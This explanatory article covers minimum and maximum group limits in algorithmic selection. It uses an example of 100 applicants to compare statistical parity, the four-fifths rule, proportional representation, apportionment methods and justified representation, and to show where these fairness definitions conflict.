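# Group-fairness limits on algorithmic selection: minimum and maximum numbers from each group

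## What does it mean to put group limits on a selection?

Many decisions involve picking a few candidates from many, such as ten applicants to interview, a first page of search results, a committee, or a small set of images to represent a huge collection. Software often makes or prepares these selections by scoring every candidate and taking the highest scorers. With group limits, whoever runs the selection sets a minimum and maximum number of places for each group of interest, such as women and men or several ethnic groups. The software then looks for the best selection within those limits.

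Researchers took up such rules because picking by score can produce a lopsided result. *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study of Google Images in which women made up 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO", although their true share was 27%. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports results from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. Nine of the first ten results for "economist" were men, although men made up only 73% of the first forty. For "market research analyst", eight of the first ten were women. These figures do not prove that the software treated anyone unfairly. Zehlike and colleagues did not know the model behind the XING ranking and assumed that gender played some part in it.

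### A pool of 100 applicants

Suppose an employer can interview ten of its 100 applicants. Sixty applicants belong to group A, thirty to group B and ten to group C, and nobody belongs to more than one group. A program has given each applicant a score.

| Group | Applicants in the pool | Highest scores | Places if the ten highest scores win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95, 93, 92, 90, 89, 88, 86, 85, 81 | 8 |
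| B | 30 | 91, 84, 82, 80 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 83, 79, 70 | 0 |

Applicants not listed in the table score no higher than the last figure in their group's row. The ten highest scores range from 95 to 84 and total 893. Group A makes up 60% of the pool and gets 80% of the places. Group C makes up 10% of the pool and gets no places, although its best applicant is only one point below the lowest selected score.

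### The rule in symbols

Write V for the pool, V_c for the members of group c, and k for the number of places. The selection S is a set of exactly k members of the pool. Group limits consist of two whole numbers for each group, a lower bound ℓ_c and an upper bound u_c, and the condition

ℓ_c ≤ |S ∩ V_c| ≤ u_c for every group c.

Here S ∩ V_c is the part of the selection that belongs to group c, and the vertical bars count its members. El Halabi, Tarnawski and colleagues state the rule in this form in *Fairness in Submodular Maximization over a Matroid Constraint* (2024) and say that many earlier studies use it.

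In the simplest version, the value of a selection is the sum of its members' scores (an additive objective), and the best selection is the permitted one with the highest sum. Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish use this set-up in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints*, presented at a database conference in 2018. They point out that without limits, "take the highest total" and "take everyone who outscores all those left out" describe the same ten people. With limits, the two rules can describe different selections, and only taking the highest total still makes sense in general.

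In the interview pool, if the employer requires at least one person from group C and sets no other limits, the best permitted selection adds the applicant from C who scored 83 and drops the lowest scorer among the original ten, who is from group B and scored 84. The total falls from 893 to 892, and group A keeps all eight of its places. A rule meant to help one small group has therefore taken a place from another small group, which the employer may not have wanted. If the employer also caps group A at seven, A's applicant with 85 drops out, B gets its second place back, and the total is 891.

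The original selection misses those last two limits, with one person too few from group C and one too many from group A. Each miss is called a violation and is measured in places. In *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2025) add up the violations across all groups, which gives a total of two here. Some algorithms meet the limits only approximately, and readers can use this total to compare how far they miss.

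Setting ℓ_c equal to u_c fixes the exact number selected from a group. A lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the group's size impose no limit. Percentages can be converted to numbers because k is fixed, so "at least 40%" means at least four of ten places, or five of twelve after rounding up. Limits on some groups also restrict the others. If B must have at least three of ten places and C at least one, then A can have at most six, even if no upper bound is set for A.

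Some sets of limits are impossible to satisfy. Upper bounds of five, three and one would leave the tenth interview place empty. Where nobody belongs to two groups, three checks settle the matter:

- no lower bound exceeds its group's upper bound or its group's size;
- the lower bounds add up to no more than k;
- the upper bounds, with the group's size in place of any bound that exceeds it, add up to at least k.

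Each person has both a sex and an ethnicity, so groups can overlap. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) gives each value of each attribute (women, men, each ethnic group) its own minimum and maximum. When groups overlap like this, the three checks are no longer enough.

The limits come from outside the algorithm. Zehlike and colleagues expect the user to supply the minimum share, based on a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. Their examples are a US federal goal of 12% for workers with disabilities and a Spanish minimum of 40% women among candidates in larger voting districts. An algorithm can find the best selection that meets the limits, if one exists, but it can't determine whether the limits are fair, or lawful for a particular employer.

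### Why ten places are not ten separate decisions

Much of the research on fair algorithms concerns decisions about one person at a time, such as whether to grant a loan. With a pass mark, one applicant's success need not affect anyone else. If the employer interviewed everyone who scored 82 or more, it would interview twelve people: eight from group A, three from B and one from C. Lowering the mark to 79 for group C alone would add a thirteenth person without removing anyone.

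With only ten places, adding one applicant means removing another, an identifiable person with their own score and group. A single application can't show whether the selection meets the limits, because the limits apply to the composition of all ten. Stoyanovich and colleagues likewise treat diversity as a property of sets, not of individual items.

Another way to seek the desired mix is to adjust individual scores, much as search engines have long given extra value to results that add variety. Two bonus points for every applicant in group C would lift the 83 to 85 and get that person an interview. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, object that such methods fail when one group's scores are much higher than the rest. If C's best applicant had scored 75, two points would have changed nothing. A lower bound works regardless of the scores, which is both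 the reason to use it and the main reason to be wary of it. If C's best applicant had scored 40, a lower bound of one would still have replaced an applicant who scored 84 with the one who scored 40.

### Where the form came from

Reserving seats by category is much older than selection by software. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) connects its model to apportionment, the theory of how to divide parliamentary seats among parties, and to a method that Steven Brams proposed in 1990 for electing a governing board. Brams combined votes with a quota for every combination of attributes, which quickly becomes unwieldy. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, whereas setting a minimum and maximum for each value of each attribute requires only twenty pairs of limits. In 2016 Jérôme Lang and Piotr Skowron instead set a target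 for each attribute value and looked for the committee closest to that ideal mix, without measuring the candidates' quality.

Group limits took their present form between 2016 and 2018, in several branches of computer science. One was data summarisation, which means choosing a few items to represent a large collection, either for people to look at or for training another algorithm. Celis, Keswani and colleagues, who presented a short version of their work in 2016, represent each image as a list of numbers and score a set of images by how much those lists differ. A visually varied set can still show almost nobody but white men, so they have the user set in advance how many images must come from each group.

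In a ranking, order matters as well as membership, because many readers stop after the first few results. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi therefore set a minimum and a maximum for each group in the first position, the first two, the first three, and so on down the list. Zehlike and colleagues also apply their limit at every point in the list, but they set only a minimum, and only for one protected group. Their minimum allows for chance. Suppose the required share is 40%. If each position went to the protected group with that probability, the first five would include none of its members about 8% of the time. This is below the 10% threshold in their example, so a list with nobody from the group in the first five fails. The second member must appear by position nine.

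Clustering is less closely related to selection, since it puts everyone in a cluster and leaves nobody out. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) colours each data point red or blue according to its group. It defines the balance of a cluster as the smaller of the two ratios, red to blue or blue to red, and requires every cluster to have a balance of at least t. This condition sets no explicit bounds on numbers, but it implies that each colour's share of the cluster must lie between t/(1+t) and 1/(1+t). With t at one half, that is between a third and two thirds. According to *Fair Correlation Clustering* (2020), later authors extended the problem to many colours, to explicit upper bounds on each colour's share, and to upper and lower bounds together.

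The version closest to the interview example comes from voting research. In late 2017, two teams working independently published models for choosing a committee of k members with a lower and an upper bound for each group. Bredereck and colleagues call these limits interval constraints. In their example, the organisers of a small research meeting on AI and economics would fill the room with well-known AI professors if they invited only the most influential authors. So they ask for at least 30% junior researchers and at least 40% women, which at a meeting of thirty means at least nine junior researchers and twelve women. The other team's model appears in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (2017), by Celis, Huang and Vishnoi. Its "candidates" can be politicians, news items with a political leaning, or the films that an airline offers its passengers.

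*Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) studies how to select a set number of members from each group so that the two most similar members of the whole selection are as different as possible. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for merging several rankings into the best possible fair list of the top k.

### Two terms from computer science

Results about group limits usually come with an approximation ratio, because for many versions of the problem no known method is both fast and always optimal. The ratio is the fraction of the best possible value that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach. In the interview pool with at least one place for C and at most seven for A, the best value is 891, so an algorithm with a ratio of one half would always return a total of at least 446. That is the worst case, and the usual result may be far better. When the aim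 is to minimize a quantity such as distance, the ratio is above one. Chierichetti and colleagues prove a ratio of three for one kind of perfectly balanced clustering, which means that the largest distance from any point to the centre of its cluster is at most three times the smallest achievable.

The second term, NP-hard, describes a problem for which a fast algorithm would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. The P versus NP question is whether one can exist, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it as still unsolved in late November.

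A problem can have a huge number of possible selections without being NP-hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people out of 100, yet the interview problem is easy because the scores add up and each applicant belongs to one group. NP-hardness also describes a problem's hardest cases, so small or well-behaved cases may still be easy to solve. But a small change can make an easy problem hard. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi prove that once candidates can belong to three or more groups each, it is NP-hard even to determine whether any selection satisfies all the limits, let alone to find the best one.

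## Which ideas of fairness can the limits express?

Group limits can express several ideas of fairness. One employer may want at least one interviewee from each group, and another may want the interviewees to mirror the applicant pool. Both set a minimum and a maximum for each group, but with different numbers. Most of these ideas compare the selection with a benchmark population, which can be the whole pool, the qualified applicants, the people whom the selected candidates will serve, or the voters who choose them.

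The employer with 100 applicants and ten interview places can try each idea in turn. Selecting by score alone gives eight places to group A, two to group B and none to group C, written below as 8/2/0.

### A minimum for everyone, or a cap on anyone

The simplest diversity rule sets the same minimum for every group, so it needs no benchmark. Requiring at least one from each group gives 8/1/1 here, the same result as the earlier minimum of one for C alone. Requiring at least two from each group gives 6/2/2, with a total score of 884 instead of 893. Because the minimum doesn't depend on group size, a minimum of two guarantees places for a fifth of group C but only a thirtieth of group A.

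The best-known rule of this kind is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League in the United States adopted in 2003. A team looking for a head coach had to interview at least one candidate from an ethnic minority, and the league later raised the number to two. The limit applies to the interview list and leaves the team free to hire whomever it likes. It also treats all minorities as one group. If B and C are both minorities, the employer's original list already contains two minority candidates, so the Rooney Rule changes nothing and group C still has no interview. (Whether such a rule improves the eventual choice is a matter for the discussion of quality.)

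A cap instead limits how many places a group can take. If no group may take more than half the places, every upper bound is five and the best selection is 5/4/1. The places that A loses go to the next-highest scorers from any other group. *Group Fairness for Knapsack Problems* (Patel, Khan and Louis, 2021) calls an upper bound "restricted dominance" and a lower bound "minority protection", terms taken from earlier work on clustering. The names fit typical uses, although a lower bound can also be set for the majority.

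Computer scientists often use "diversity rule" to mean proportionality to the pool, a much stronger demand than one person from each group. El Halabi and colleagues list diversity rules among the ideas that group limits cover, and refer readers for details to the multiwinner voting paper by Celis and colleagues. That paper describes diversity rules as requiring the share of minorities in the committee to match their share of the applicants. El Halabi and colleagues also cite two works on recruitment, *Effective Recruiting for Diversity* by Cohoon, Cohoon and colleagues (2013), a two-page conference piece about recruiting women into computing, and *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* by Biddle (2006), a handbook for employers who use tests.

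*Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* uses "diversity" in a third sense, to mean only how much the selected items differ from one another. It treats the required numbers from each group as fairness. Readers should therefore check which of the three meanings applies when an algorithm is said to "guarantee diversity".

### The same shares as the pool

Statistical parity means that every group has the same selection rate, which is the fraction of its members who get a place. With ten places for 100 applicants, the rate is 10%, so A gets six places, B three and C one. Each group's lower and upper bounds both equal its number of places. The best selection within these bounds has a total score of 887. Requiring equal selection rates is the same as requiring each group's share of the places to match its share of the applicants.

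Exact parity is often impossible or needlessly strict, so a tolerance helps. Write s for a group's share of the pool and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the largest permitted gap between that share and the group's share of the selection. If the group has x of the k places, the condition is

|x/k − s| ≤ ξ, which is the same as k(s − ξ) ≤ x ≤ k(s + ξ).

Since x is a whole number, the lower bound is k(s − ξ) rounded up and the upper bound is k(s + ξ) rounded down:

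ℓ = ⌈k(s − ξ)⌉ and u = ⌊k(s + ξ)⌋.

A negative lower bound becomes zero. Celis and colleagues state the matching condition on the bounds twice. The first version mistakenly has "1 − max" instead of "max", so a small tolerance would require bounds far from the group's share. The correct version, in a later section, requires both bounds to be within ξ of the share.

With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the employer may select five to seven people from A, two to four from B and up to two from C. The best permitted selection is 7/2/1. With a tolerance of five points, the ranges are 5.5 to 6.5 places for A, 2.5 to 3.5 for B and 0.5 to 1.5 for C, so 6/3/1 is again the only possibility. The same is true of any tolerance below ten points, because one place is a tenth of the selection.

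The same tolerance also lets selection rates vary more for small groups than for large ones. Ten points either way allows A's selection rate to range from 8.3% to 11.7%, but C's can range from zero to 20%. An employer who worries mainly about small groups could give them a smaller tolerance, as Celis and colleagues allow, or require at least one person from each.

Parity is a demanding standard that even a lottery would usually miss. If the employer drew ten names at random, the result would be exactly 6/3/1 only about 12% of the time, and within ten points of parity for every group about 59% of the time. So missing parity doesn't show that a procedure was biased. Chance matters less in large selections. Celis and colleagues prove that a random committee with k places, drawn from p groups, very probably meets limits of this kind if k is at least 100 ln p and the tolerance is at least √(3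 ln p / k). With three groups and a tolerance of five points, this guarantee needs about 1,320 places. The guarantee is cautious, and smaller committees may come close enough to parity without it.

Celis and colleagues call proportionality to the pool "diversity" and proportionality to the voters "statistical parity". These names can also mislead, because in most of the fairness literature statistical parity concerns the people the decision is about, such as the employer's applicants.

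An employer may object that many applicants could not do the job and should not count. Under equal opportunity, only qualified applicants count, and the selection rate among them must be the same in each group. Suppose a score of 82 or more marks an applicant as qualified. Then eight people qualify from A, three from B and one from C, and their proportional shares of ten places are 6.7, 2.5 and 0.8. Rounding down for the minimum and up for the maximum gives six or seven places for A, two or three for B, and none or one for C. The best selection within these limits takes seven people from A, two from B and one from C.

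The selection rates among qualified people are then 88% for A, 67% for B and 100% for C, which is about as close to equal as possible with such small numbers. The bounds apply to everyone in a group, qualified or not, so they express equal opportunity only if the algorithm fills the places with qualified people. They also depend on the pass mark. If the scores understate the quality of one group, the employer will count too few of its members as qualified and set that group's bounds too low.

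### The four-fifths rule

Another way to compare selection rates is to divide one by another. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978) do this in what US employment lawyers call the four-fifths rule. If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law.

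When the employer selects by score alone, it selects 13.3% of group A, 6.7% of group B and nobody from group C. B's rate is half of A's and C's is zero, so both are below four fifths of A's rate.

Only one way of dividing the ten places passes:

- If C has no place, its rate is zero, and the selection fails.
- If C has one place, its rate is 10%. The other rates must then lie between 8% and 12.5%, because neither may be below four fifths of C's rate, and C's may not be below four fifths of theirs. That means five to seven places for A and exactly three for B. Since the total is ten, A gets six.
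- If C has two places, its rate is 20%, and the other groups need at least 16%. That takes ten places for A and five for B, so the selection would need at least 17 places. More places for C make matters worse.

The rule gives 6/3/1, the same as exact parity. It tolerates a gap of a fifth, but each person selected from group C changes that group's rate by ten percentage points.

Whether any selection can pass the four-fifths test depends on the number of places. With nine places 5/3/1 passes, and with eleven 7/3/1 does, but nothing passes with eight or fewer, or with 12 to 16. An employer who interviewed 14 people from this pool would therefore fail the test whomever it chose. Under the guidelines, however, a gap that fails the test may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The guidelines use the ratio to flag a procedure for scrutiny,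 whereas an algorithm with hard limits would treat it as a condition that every selection must meet.

The four-fifths rule also doesn't translate exactly into one minimum and one maximum for each group, because each group's permitted range depends on how many places the other groups receive. With fifty places, six divisions among groups A, B and C satisfy the rule: 28/17/5, 29/16/5, 30/15/5, 31/14/5, 32/13/5 and 29/15/6. Limits wide enough to allow all six would also allow 31/13/6, which breaks the rule because B's selection rate is only 72% of C's.

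El Halabi and colleagues mention earlier work by Yuan and Tang in which every group has the same minimum selection rate a and the same maximum rate b. If a is at least four fifths of b, every selection within those limits passes the four-fifths rule, so the limits are a safe substitute for it. A minimum of 8% and a maximum of 10%, for instance, leave the employer with 6/3/1. However, the limits can exclude some selections that the rule would accept.

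Celis and colleagues somewhat loosely give the 80% rule as an example of keeping a group's share of the selection close to its share of the pool. A selection of 7/2/1 keeps every group within ten points of its share of the pool, but B's selection rate is only 57% of A's, which fails the rule.

### The shares of the people represented

Proportional representation matches the selection to the population it represents or serves, which sometimes matters more than matching the pool of candidates. A council should resemble its voters even if few members of some group stand for election, and a health service may want its patient panel to resemble its patients. If the people the employer serves are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, proportional representation gives 5/3/2, with a total score of 878. Group C gets two places, although it makes up only a tenth of the applicants.

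When the shares do not give whole numbers of places, Celis and colleagues follow the political scientist Burt Monroe's 1995 work on "fully proportional representation". If n_c of n voters prefer group c, that group's proportional share of the k places is k·n_c/n. The lower bound is this number rounded down, and the upper bound is the number rounded up. With nine places, the employer's groups A, B and C have proportional shares of 4.5, 2.7 and 1.8, so A may have four or five places, B two or three, and C one or two.

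Rounding minimums down and maximums up always leaves at least one possible division, because the minimums add up to no more than k and the maximums to no less. The tolerance formula above rounds the opposite way, so a small tolerance can leave no solution. The pool must still contain enough people from each group. If the employer had sixty places, 20% of them would be twelve, but only ten people from C have applied. This shortage can't happen when the pool is the benchmark.

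A looser version keeps only the minimums. Markus Brill, Jean-François Laslier and Piotr Skowron used it in 2017 and called it lower quota. With nine places, A must have at least four, B two and C one. The two remaining places go to the highest scorers, both from A, so the result is 6/2/1. Under Monroe's maximum of five for A, one of those places would have gone to B, giving 5/3/1. Lower quota guarantees every group a fair minimum, and Monroe's version also limits how many of the remaining places one group can take.

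The voters who prefer a group's candidates are not necessarily the voters who belong to that group. Celis and colleagues count voters by preference when they discuss proportional representation and by membership when they discuss statistical parity. If many voters from group A prefer a candidate from group C, the two counts lead to different bounds.

### Turning fractions into places

Monroe's bounds leave some places open, which are then filled by score. An employer who wants one exact number for each group needs a rounding method, and the choice of method can determine whether a small group gets any places.

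Suppose there are seven interviews, and the employer again compares the selection with the pool. The proportional numbers are 4.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 0.7 for C. The largest-remainder method first gives each group the whole part of its number, which is four, two and zero. The remaining interview goes to the group with the largest fraction left over, which is C with 0.7, so the result is 4/2/1.

Many countries use the D'Hondt method to share out parliamentary seats. It divides each group's size by one, two, three and so on, and gives the places to the highest results.

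| Group | Divided by 1 | by 2 | by 3 | by 4 | by 5 | by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 |

The seven highest figures are 60, 30, 30, 20, 15, 15 and 12. Five belong to A and two to B, so the result is 5/2/0. Each figure is the number of applicants per place that a group would have after receiving that place. A has twelve applicants per place with five places, while C would have only ten with one.

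Both results can be defended as "proportional", and both lie within Monroe's bounds. D'Hondt tends to favour large groups. The Sainte-Laguë method, which divides by one, three, five and so on, is more favourable to small ones and gives 4/2/1 here. If the employer sets only Monroe's bounds, without choosing a method, selecting by score gives 5/2/0.

A tolerance of two percentage points would require C to have between 0.56 and 0.84 of a place, which is impossible because places are whole. The smallest tolerance that permits any selection is about 4.3 points, and it permits only 4/2/1. The largest-remainder method, which gives 4/2/1, therefore keeps the largest departure from the pool's shares as small as possible.

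### Equal and nearly equal shares

Equal representation gives every group the same number of places, whatever its size. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* mentions it alongside proportional representation as a common aim. Ten places don't divide evenly among three groups, so the employer can set a minimum of three and a maximum of four for each. The extra place goes to A, whose next applicant has the highest score, and the result is 4/3/3. The employer interviews 30% of group C and less than 7% of group A. Equal representation can therefore give applicants from different groups very unequal chances of an interview. Such differences may be acceptable when selecting a sample of images but hard to defend to a rejected applicant.

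Degressive proportionality is a compromise between equal and proportional shares. Larger groups get more places than smaller ones, but fewer per person. Celis and colleagues cite Yukio Koriyama and others, who argue that minorities should have disproportionately many representatives, and use Lionel Penrose's square-root law as an example. Penrose considered assemblies where each delegate votes on behalf of a whole population. In a population of n people who decide by majority, one voter's chance of tipping the result is roughly proportional to 1/√n. Giving each delegate a voting weight proportional to √n therefore evens out individual voters' influence.

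The three groups are in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 among the people the employer serves, and the square roots of these numbers are about 7.1, 5.5 and 4.5. Dividing ten places in proportion to the square roots gives 4.2, 3.2 and 2.6, which the largest-remainder method rounds to 4/3/3. Celis and colleagues instead round each number down to get a minimum, and set no effective maximum. The minimums are then four, three and two, and the tenth place goes to A on score. The result is 5/3/2, the same as under ordinary proportionality. With so few places, rounding down can erase the advantage that the law was supposed to give small groups.

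Penrose's argument also doesn't apply to a list of interviewees, who don't vote on anyone's behalf. An employer who wants a degressive rule needs another reason, such as ensuring that a small group has more than a token presence.

### Ideas that do not fit the form

El Halabi and colleagues write that group limits cover diversity rules, statistical parity and proportional representation. This is broadly right, with the reservation about the four-fifths rule, but limits on numbers don't cover every idea of fairness between groups.

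Limits on the number of items chosen from each group don't account for differences in the items' size. If a government chooses projects for farming, education and defence, a minimum of two projects for each sector does little to control how the money is divided. Patel and colleagues therefore also study limits on the total cost or total value of the chosen items in each category. Counting the items chosen from each group also doesn't measure how much a selection benefits people outside the pool. El Halabi and colleagues describe work that guarantees each group a minimum benefit, even when the groups are not parts of the pool.

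Justified representation, from the theory of voting, departs furthest from group limits. It applies to elections where voters can approve any number of candidates. With n voters and k places, n/k voters are enough to deserve one place. If at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve someone in the selection.

A stronger version, extended justified representation, covers larger blocs. If at least L·n/k voters all approve the same L candidates, at least one of those voters must approve at least L members of the selection. The rule guarantees this for only one voter per bloc because in some elections no selection can achieve it for every voter in every such bloc.

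Justified representation protects any set of voters that is large enough and whose members agree, whatever their sex or ethnicity, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups matter. Suppose 100 employees vote on which ten applicants to interview, so that ten employees are enough to deserve one place. Twenty of them work nights, and they approve only the two applicants who have worked nights before, both from group B, with scores of 82 and 80. The best 6/3/1 selection includes B's applicants with scores of 91, 84 and 82. It meets every group limit but includes only one of the night workers' two applicants, and extended justified representation entitles them to both. Conversely, if all 100 employees approved every applicant from A and nobody else, a selection of ten people from A would satisfy justified representation.

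The two approaches overlap in one special case, when every voter approves all the candidates from their own group and no others. Extended justified representation then guarantees each group its lower quota, provided that enough of its members are in the pool. Employees who split 50/30/20 and voted that way would produce a 5/3/2 selection. Anyone can check a group limit by counting, but checking whether a selection satisfies extended justified representation is computationally hard in general.

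### The rules side by side

The figures below are for ten places. The last column gives the permitted selection with the highest total score. Where this selection differs between rules, the employer has to choose a rule.

| Rule | Benchmark | Bounds for A, B and C | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one from each group | None | At least 1 each | 8/1/1 |
| Rooney Rule, with B and C as minorities | None | At least 1 from B and C together | 8/2/0 |
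| No group above half | None | At most 5 each | 5/4/1 |
| Statistical parity, exact | The pool (60/30/10) | Exactly 6, 3 and 1 | 6/3/1 |
| Statistical parity within ten points | The pool | 5–7, 2–4 and 0–2 | 7/2/1 |
| Four-fifths rule | The pool, through selection rates | Only 6, 3 and 1 pass | 6/3/1 |
| Equal opportunity, with a pass mark of 82 | The qualified (8, 3 and 1 people) | 6–7, 2–3 and 0–1 | 7/2/1 |
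| Proportional representation | The people served or the voters (50/30/20) | Exactly 5, 3 and 2 | 5/3/2 |
| Square-root law, as minimums | The people served or the voters | At least 4, 3 and 2 | 5/3/2 |
| Equal representation | None | 3–4 each | 4/3/3 |
| Justified representation | The voters' ballots | No fixed bounds | Depends on the ballots |

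## Where do the definitions contradict each other?

The rules in the table above lead to seven different selections from one pool, but some of the rules are compatible. A 6/3/1 selection, for instance, has equal selection rates and includes at least one person from each group. Other pairs of rules contradict each other, so an employer who follows one must break the other, however good the algorithm is.

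### Equal selection rates or equal opportunity

Suppose the employer lowers the pass mark from 82 to 80, and 30 people from A, nine from B and one from C reach it. With ten places for 40 qualified applicants, equal opportunity requires one place for every four qualified applicants in each group, which is 7.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.25 for C. Statistical parity still requires six for A, three for B and one for C. Rounding doesn't remove the conflict, because 7.5 can become seven or eight but not six. If the employer follows statistical parity, it interviews 20% of the qualified applicants from A, 33% of those from B, and the only one from C.

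Small numbers are not the cause. Besides its selection rate, three fractions describe how a group fares:

- the base rate, which is the fraction of its members who are qualified;
- the true positive rate, which is the fraction of its qualified members who get a place;
- the precision, which is the fraction of its places that go to qualified people.

Suppose a group has N members, of whom Q are qualified, and receives x places, of which q go to qualified people. Its precision is q/x, and q/x = (q/Q) × (Q/N) ÷ (x/N). In words,

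precision = (true positive rate × base rate) / selection rate.

Parity requires the same selection rate for every group, and equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate. If both hold, precision must be proportional to the base rate, unless no qualified people are selected. The base rates here are 50%, 30% and 10%, so places given to group A would go to qualified people five times as often as places given to group C.

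With every number multiplied by ten, there are 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 from A, 90 from B and ten from C are qualified, and parity divides the 100 interview places 60/30/10. Group A's 60 places can cover at most 20% of its qualified members. To match that rate, the employer must select 18 qualified people from B and two from C. The other 12 places for B and eight for C must go to unqualified people, even though eight qualified applicants from C are turned away. An employer who interviews only qualified people can satisfy either rule, but can satisfy both only if the base rates are equal.

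Two well-known impossibility theorems rest on similar arithmetic. Both grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

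Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that one led to the other. If p is a group's base rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

The false positive rate is the fraction of non-reoffenders whom the program rates as high risk. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If the program had a precision of 60% and a true positive rate of 70% in both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white ones. Chouldechova assumes a yes-or-no rating, different base rates and a program that gets some of its high-risk ratings wrong.

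Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for scores that express probabilities. In each group, a score of 30% should mean that 30% of the people with that score turn out positive. People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The limit holds even if the scorer knows the true share of positives for every combination of recorded characteristics.

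Neither theorem concerns statistical parity or a fixed number of places, so neither applies directly to the interview list. The exception for perfect prediction doesn't carry over either, because the example above assumes the score perfectly identifies who is qualified, and parity still conflicts with equal opportunity.

### Which population to compare with

Group C makes up 20% of the people the employer serves, 10% of the applicants and 2.5% of the qualified applicants. Its proportional share of the ten places is therefore two places, one place or a quarter of a place, depending on the benchmark. C's share halves between the people served and the applicants, then falls by three quarters between the applicants and the qualified applicants. The employer decides which of these losses to make up for when it chooses a benchmark.

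That decision depends on why the losses occurred. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish between a person's innate potential, the abilities the person has developed, and the measurements an employer sees. Measurement bias arises when CVs or tests understate one group's abilities. What they call life's bias arises earlier, when unequal schools, money or connections turn equal potential into unequal ability. Both can produce the same pattern in the data. In an example they take from the philosopher Reuben Binns, women have worse records of repaying loans than men. This may be because lenders give men more leeway with late payments, which distorts the records, or because more women are single parents, which makes repayment harder.

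An employer who uses qualified people as the benchmark assumes that the pass mark measures ability equally well in every group, and that someone else is responsible for correcting unequal ability, whatever its cause.

If the benchmark is the applicant pool, the employer sets aside the gap in qualifications but takes as given who chose to apply. That makes sense if the test is biased, or if the gap results from an injustice that the employer wants to offset. It makes less sense if members of C didn't apply because they expected to be rejected or never heard about the job. Parity can even reward an employer for discouraging applicants. If half of C's ten applicants withdrew, C's proportional share would fall from one place to about half a place.

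An employer that uses the people it serves as the benchmark treats the make-up of the applicant pool as irrelevant, or as something to compensate for. The resulting 5/3/2 selection gives interviews to 20% of C's applicants and about 8% of A's. An applicant from A might reasonably complain, and the employer would have to justify the difference by referring to the people it serves, who may need staff who know their circumstances.

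*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that "demographic population representativity", a measure that some legal frameworks recommend, is equivalent to statistical parity. For the interview list, however, the two match only if "population" means the applicants. If it means the public, they give different splits, 5/3/2 and 6/3/1.

### Quotas for candidates or representation for voters

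Suppose 100 voters are filling two seats. They form two camps of 50, and each camp approves only its own two female candidates. If the rules require one man and one woman, one camp gets a representative and the other gets none, because the second seat goes to a man nobody approved.

Under justified representation, 50 voters who agree on a candidate are enough to deserve one of the two seats. Each camp must therefore have a representative, so both winners must be women. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) prove in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that a committee satisfying justified representation exists for any set of ballots. A simple way to find one is to keep adding the candidate approved by the most voters who are still unrepresented. The gender rule is just as easy to satisfy by itself, but in this election no committee satisfies both.

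The contradiction arises even though the voting standard, justified representation, is not unusually strict. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, call it "a very weak axiom" because it requires only that one voter in each deserving bloc has an approved candidate on the committee.

The number of seats matters more. *DiRe Committee* (2021) considers both kinds of demand together, with minimums for groups of candidates and for sections of the electorate. In the two-seat election, one man and one representative for each camp add up to three people, so a third seat would remove the conflict. Larger committees usually have spare seats. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2021) finds that fewer than half the seats are typically enough to satisfy justified representation. The rest can go to whichever sex is below its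 minimum, although finding a committee that satisfies both demands is NP-hard in the worst case.

Voting researchers also disagree about what representation is for. The usual measure of diversity counts the voters who have at least one approved candidate on the committee. Suppose employees split 50/30/20 into three groups and approve only candidates from their own group. On a committee of ten, proportional representation requires a 5/3/2 split of seats. By the diversity measure, 8/1/1 is just as good, because every voter has a representative. Chingoma and colleagues argue that when diversity of opinion is the goal, larger blocs should not receive more seats.

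### The people within a group

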